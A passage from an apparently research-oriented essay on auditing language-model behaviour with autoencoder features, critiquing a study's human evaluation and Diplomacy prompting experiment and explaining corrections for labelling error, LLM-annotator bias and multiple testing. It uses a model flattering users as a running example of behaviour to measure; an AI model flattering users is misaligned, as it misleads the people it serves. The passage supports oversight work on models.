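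These percentages are based on very few responses. There were 277 responses for 18 hypotheses, or about 15 each, and this total probably includes the responses given without a hypothesis. The printed accuracies also suggest small samples, since 0.89, 0.71 and 0.22 are what eight out of nine, five out of seven and two out of nine would give. If each hypothesis had eight responses and everyone guessed, about 2.6 of the 18 hypotheses would score 75% or more, and another 2.6 would score 25% or less. The actual numbers were five and six. That is a wider spread than guessing alone would suggest, but there are too few responses to be confident about any one hypothesis.

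Part of the spread may come from the excerpts, because each hypothesis had only five pairs and some pairs are easier than others. The design accounted for this by showing people the same pairs with and without the hypothesis. But the published differences all use the shared 48% as their baseline, so a hypothesis that happened to get easy pairs will look helpful.

Oddly, some hints seemed to push accuracy well below chance. Yan and colleagues point out that several of the foreign-language pairs contained no foreign language, so people looking for it had nothing to base a choice on. The wording may also have been a problem. Three of the 18 hypotheses described something that decreased during training, and accuracy on these was 25%, 20% and 0%. People may have remembered the behaviour but forgotten its direction, and so chosen the excerpt that showed it as the later one. If so, clearer instructions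 might have raised accuracy on some hypotheses that now appear harmful.

The task was also unfair to the summaries, because 250 tokens are rarely enough to confirm a claim about whole games, such as "the agent is less often eliminated in the first few years of the game". The developers who liked these hypotheses might have used them well with full transcripts. They had also answered a different question, which was whether they wanted to explore a hypothesis further, and they could do so and then find it useless.

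Even so, the study is a good reason to distrust ratings of helpfulness. Auditors could repeat it fairly cheaply with random excerpts, more people and a third condition in which people get a hypothesis for a different feature. The third condition would show whether the right hypothesis helps more than a mismatched one.

### Can the hypotheses improve play?

If the behaviours that increased during the successful run are good Diplomacy, an untrained model told to adopt them should play better. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding ten of the hypothesised behaviours, each with three examples from the transcripts, to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score was 43.65, about 14% higher than the 38.20 it scored with standard instructions.

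The reported statistics don't match the reported number of games. The paper describes ten games with the extra instructions and ten without, and gives spreads of 8.06 and 2.24. If these are standard deviations, the test statistic should be

$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{\dfrac{8.06^2}{10} + \dfrac{2.24^2}{10}}} \approx 2.06$$

The paper reports $t = 2.91$ and $p = 0.006$, which is what twenty games in each condition would give. Either there were more games than the paper describes, or the calculation used the wrong number of games. With ten games in each condition, the p-value would be between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on the version of the test, which is suggestive but just misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

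Even a correct p-value would not show what caused the improvement. The added text contained thirty examples of play, some with specific opening moves, so the model may have benefited from the tactics in them rather than from the behaviours the features identified. At least two of the ten items, a focus on attacking Germany and a willingness to take risks, also closely match hypotheses from the LLM summaries. A fairer comparison would use equally long instructions in the other group of games, with thirty examples drawn at random from the same successful run.

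## Can feature counts show that two models behave differently?

A feature can agree fairly well with coders, and even predict something outside the text, but still give a false comparison of two models. It may make more mistakes on one model's transcripts than on the other's. The difference in counts may also be a chance result that the auditor noticed only because the search covered tens of thousands of features.

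### A difference that does not exist

The share of transcripts on which a feature is active depends on how common the behaviour is and on both kinds of error:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{recall} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

The first product is the flattery the feature catches, and the second is its false alarms. Suppose models A and B both flatter the user in 5% of transcripts, and the "flatters the user" feature has recall of 0.6 on both. Its specificity is 0.98 on A's transcripts but 0.95 on B's, because B's enthusiastic style sometimes triggers the feature even when B isn't flattering the user.

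| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery caught | 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% | 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% |
| False alarms | 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9% | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% |
| Observed rate | 4.9% | 7.75% |

An auditor would report that B flatters users almost 3 percentage points more often than A. More transcripts would only make the auditor more confident in this mistake. The gap has a p-value of about 0.009 with 1,000 transcripts from each model, and it is more than eight times its standard error with 10,000 from each. Because 95% of the transcripts contain no flattery, even a specificity of 0.95 produces enough false alarms to make up most of B's marks.

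Errors can also hide a real difference. If A flattered in 9.9% of its transcripts, the feature would be active on 7.7% of them, and the two models would look the same. When both models have the same error rates, the measured gap equals the real gap multiplied by (recall + specificity − 1). If both had A's error rates, a real gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as 5.8.

### Undoing the errors

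An auditor who knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does for LLM judges:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It gives 0.029/0.58 = 5% for A and 0.0275/0.55 = 5% for B.

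The correction works only if it uses each model's own error rates. If the auditor hand-codes only A's transcripts and assumes that the feature has the same error rates on B's, B's corrected rate is 0.0575/0.58, or 9.9%, and the false gap grows from 3 points to 5. Averaging the two models' specificities also produces a false gap of 5 points, with corrected rates of 2.5% for A and 7.5% for B.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem with real judges. Mistral Large graded answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The 95% confidence intervals for both of these estimates excluded zero.

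Separate error rates removed the confident mistake but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. The interval is wide because the correction divides by recall + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers (guessing would give 0). Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. The problem is milder in the flattery example, where overestimating A's specificity by one point would raise its corrected rate from 5% to 6.6%. Even 1,000 hand-coded transcripts leave the specificity uncertain by almost one point.

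Sharing error rates between models can mislead auditors even when the rates do not differ significantly. In Fiedler's results for mathematics questions, the judge's accuracy on the two models did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 clearly behind by 8.9 points when it was really 0.3 points ahead.

### Combining hand codes with machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the division. In the form that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the estimated rate is

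$$\hat\theta = \hat p_{\text{all}} + (\bar Y_{\text{coded}} - \hat p_{\text{coded}})$$

Here $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is the share of all transcripts on which the feature is active, $\hat p_{\text{coded}}$ is the same share in the hand-coded sample, and $\bar Y_{\text{coded}}$ is the share of that sample in which coders found flattery. Suppose the feature is active on 7.75% of B's 100,000 transcripts. In a random sample of 1,000, it is active on 8.2%, and coders find flattery in 5.4%. The estimate is 7.75 + 5.4 − 8.2 = 4.95%. The feature's false alarms are about equally common in the sample and the whole collection, so they cancel out. The feature was also active slightly more often in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample contained more flattery than the whole collection, so the estimate is lower than the coders' 5.4%.

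Prediction-powered inference requires the coded transcripts to be a random sample of the ones under study. Lee and colleagues show that its estimate is biased if flattery is more common in the coded set than in the collection. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, provided recall and specificity are the same in both sets. An auditor with 200 flattering and 200 ordinary replies collected earlier from the same model could therefore use the correction but not prediction-powered inference.

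A refinement called PPI++ also limits the damage from a poor feature. It estimates the rate as $\bar Y_{\text{coded}} + \lambda(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{coded}})$ and sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the feature is useless, $\lambda$ is zero and the estimate uses only the hand codes. The next table applies each method to the flattery example, with 1,000 randomly chosen hand-coded transcripts per model and a practically unlimited number of machine-labelled ones.

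| Method | Standard error for A (points) | Standard error for B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand codes alone | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| PPI++ | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the hand codes alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven LLM judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot replies, although the correction did better than hand codes alone for one judge on an easier benchmark. PPI++ makes the 1,000 coded transcripts as informative as about 1,520 for model A and 1,250 for model B. This gain is useful, but the difference between the models still has a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

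Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, present a more flexible method, design-based supervised learning. It replaces each transcript's label with a corrected value:

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

$\hat g_i$ is the predicted probability that transcript $i$ contains flattery. A program trained on hand-coded transcripts other than $i$ makes this prediction from the feature and any other useful information. $R_i$ is 1 if coders read transcript $i$ and 0 otherwise, $Y_i$ is the code they assign, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the auditor's sampling plan selects the transcript.

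Suppose the program predicts 0.3 for every transcript in a group, 20% of the transcripts contain flattery, and the auditor codes a random tenth of them. The uncoded transcripts keep the value 0.3. A coded transcript gets 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3 if it contains flattery and 0.3 − 10 × 0.3 = −2.7 if it doesn't. These values make no sense individually, but their expected average is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (0.2 × 7.3 − 0.8 × 2.7) = 0.2, the true rate. The corrected values can go into a regression that compares the models while accounting for factors such as the type of request.

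The method needs no assumption about how good the machine labels are, but the auditor must know every transcript's chance of being selected for hand coding, and none of these chances can be zero. Auditors can code a larger share of the transcripts on which the feature is active, but they can't skip the rest or choose transcripts because they look interesting. They also have to trust the hand codes, which the method treats as correct.

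The gain depends on how accurate the machine labels are. In a regression on bills in the US Congress, Egami and colleagues reduced the typical error by 14% compared with hand codes alone, and by 31% with better machine labels. They also used 100 hand codes to estimate how common various categories were. On a misinformation task, where the language model was 78% accurate, the typical error fell from 5.0 to 4.3 points. On a toxicity task, where it was 57% accurate, the error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9. The raw machine labels were off by 35 points on the toxicity task, so the method protected against a large error even though it added little precision.

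### How often the choice of annotator changes the answer

A comparison can still be wrong when overall accuracy is high. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a drug study in which three annotators read patients' notes for side effects, and the true effect of the drug was 1.0. An annotator with 85% accuracy and purely random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. The other two were 94% accurate. The one that mostly missed side effects in treated patients led to an estimate of 0.37, and the one that mostly missed them in untreated patients led to 1.43.

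They also had eight language models score essays from a real trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. The model that agreed best with the human scores did not give the effect closest to 0.44. In a second reanalysis, on whether Russian state television credits officials for good economic news, using some models reversed the original finding.

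In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often annotation by language models leads to wrong conclusions. They used 18 models for 37 annotation tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels, either on whether the difference was significant or on its direction. The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These averages give equal weight to cases with and without a significant difference in the human labels.

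An analyst who wants a particular result has even more opportunity to produce it. In 94% of cases where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of language model and prompt did show one. Whether a prompt was detailed or included examples seemed to matter little, accounting for less than 1% of the variation that a statistical model explained. But the statistical model explained only 15% of the total variation, so this is weak evidence that these prompt choices have little effect.

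The 31% may overstate the danger today, because the strongest model in the study was GPT-4o. Some results were also so close to the significance threshold that changing a few labels could move them across it. But newer models have not removed the problem. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 on tweets by members of Congress. In the hand-coded data, Republicans' tweets were uncivil less often than Democrats', after accounting for chamber and gender. All ten combinations of language model and prompt style gave the opposite result, and eight of these reversals were statistically significant.

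Design-based supervised learning brought all ten estimates close to the hand-coded result but widened their confidence intervals. With a tenth of the tweets hand-coded, the interval was 0.30 wide for the best language model and 0.46 for the worst, compared with 0.25 for the hand codes alone. Combining three open models only narrowed it to about the same width as the hand codes alone. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that such corrections prevented false positives but missed many more real differences than uncorrected labels did. On average, using 1,000 human labels without any machine labels led to the fewest wrong conclusions, but about 20% of conclusions were still wrong.

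*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that some language models avoid labelling texts as harmful while others do so too freely, which distorts estimates of how common harmful behaviour is.

All of these studies concern language models used as annotators. Auditors who use features have no prompt to reword, but they still choose a reader model, an autoencoder, and whether one active token is enough to count a feature as present. To limit how much these choices can influence the result, they can make them before comparing the models and, as with topic models, report results for several versions.

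### Searching through 65,536 features

Even a feature that makes no errors can mislead an auditor who found it by searching through many features. Suppose two models behave identically, and an auditor tests all 65,536 features in the autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used, each at the usual 5% level. About 3,277 features will show a significant difference by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each feature then needs a p-value below 0.05/65,536, or about 7.6 in ten million, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. However, the corrected test misses smaller differences. If a feature appears in about 5% of each model's replies, and there are 1,000 replies per model, a single test requires a gap of 1.9 percentage points, while Bonferroni requires 4.8.

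Auditors who can accept a few false alarms can control the false discovery rate instead, with a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{65{,}536} \times 0.05$$

They then report the first $k$ features. If $k$ is 400, the cut-off is about 0.0003, and on average at most 5% of the reported features, about 20 here, should be false alarms. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence. Many features overlap in complicated ways, so auditors may want the stricter version developed for such cases.

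These procedures limit false findings caused by chance, but not those caused by labelling errors. With 10,000 transcripts per model, the false gap between A and B would easily pass the Bonferroni threshold.

They also don't correct exaggerated differences. Suppose 100 features are each really 2 points more common in B's replies, and each measured gap is typically off by 1 point. If the errors are independent, the largest measured gap will be about 4.5 points, so an auditor who reports only that feature will report a difference more than twice the real one.

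The remedy is to measure the difference on texts that played no part in choosing the feature. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) recommends splitting the collection before looking at it. The researcher uses one half to discover, name and check categories and to settle the rules for applying them, then uses the other half to check the categories again and estimate the difference. Using the same documents for both steps can make noise look like an effect, even when the researcher is honest.

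In a comparison of models, replies to the same prompt should go into the same half because they tend to be similar. If the first half produces ten hypotheses, the Bonferroni correction in the second half has to cover only those ten, which gives a threshold of 0.05/10, or 0.005. An auditor who revises a definition after seeing the second half can't test it on that half again. Splitting leaves fewer texts for each step, but an auditor who can run the models can generate new replies for the measurement.

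Jiang and colleagues used an LLM judge to grade the same replies they had searched, so its grades could not correct for chance differences in that sample. Chance can't explain gaps as large as Grok-4's 46 points, but it matters much more for their one-point threshold. With 1,000 replies from each model, the measured rates of a property that both models show 5% of the time will often differ by a percentage point through chance alone.

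### Is it simpler to label everything with a language model?

By this point, the auditor has run an autoencoder, hand-coded hundreds of transcripts from each model and perhaps paid for a judge. A reader could reasonably ask why the auditor didn't have the judge label everything from the start.

For a single behaviour the auditor can already define, this objection is mostly right. Using a judge instead of the feature saves little hand-coding, because the judge also requires hand-coded transcripts from each model, but a good judge makes those transcripts more informative. If a judge had a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 in the flattery example, PPI++ would make 1,000 hand-coded transcripts as informative as about 3,700. With the feature, the figures were 1,520 and 1,250.

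Features save the most work when the auditor does not yet know what to look for. A judge would have to make 131 million verdicts to check 2,000 replies for 65,536 properties, but after a feature search it has only a few hypotheses to check.

Features can also help when a collection is too large for a judge to read. An auditor with ten million transcripts can use a feature to draw a stratified sample for hand coding. With only a few thousand transcripts and a behaviour that is already known, the auditor has little reason to use features.
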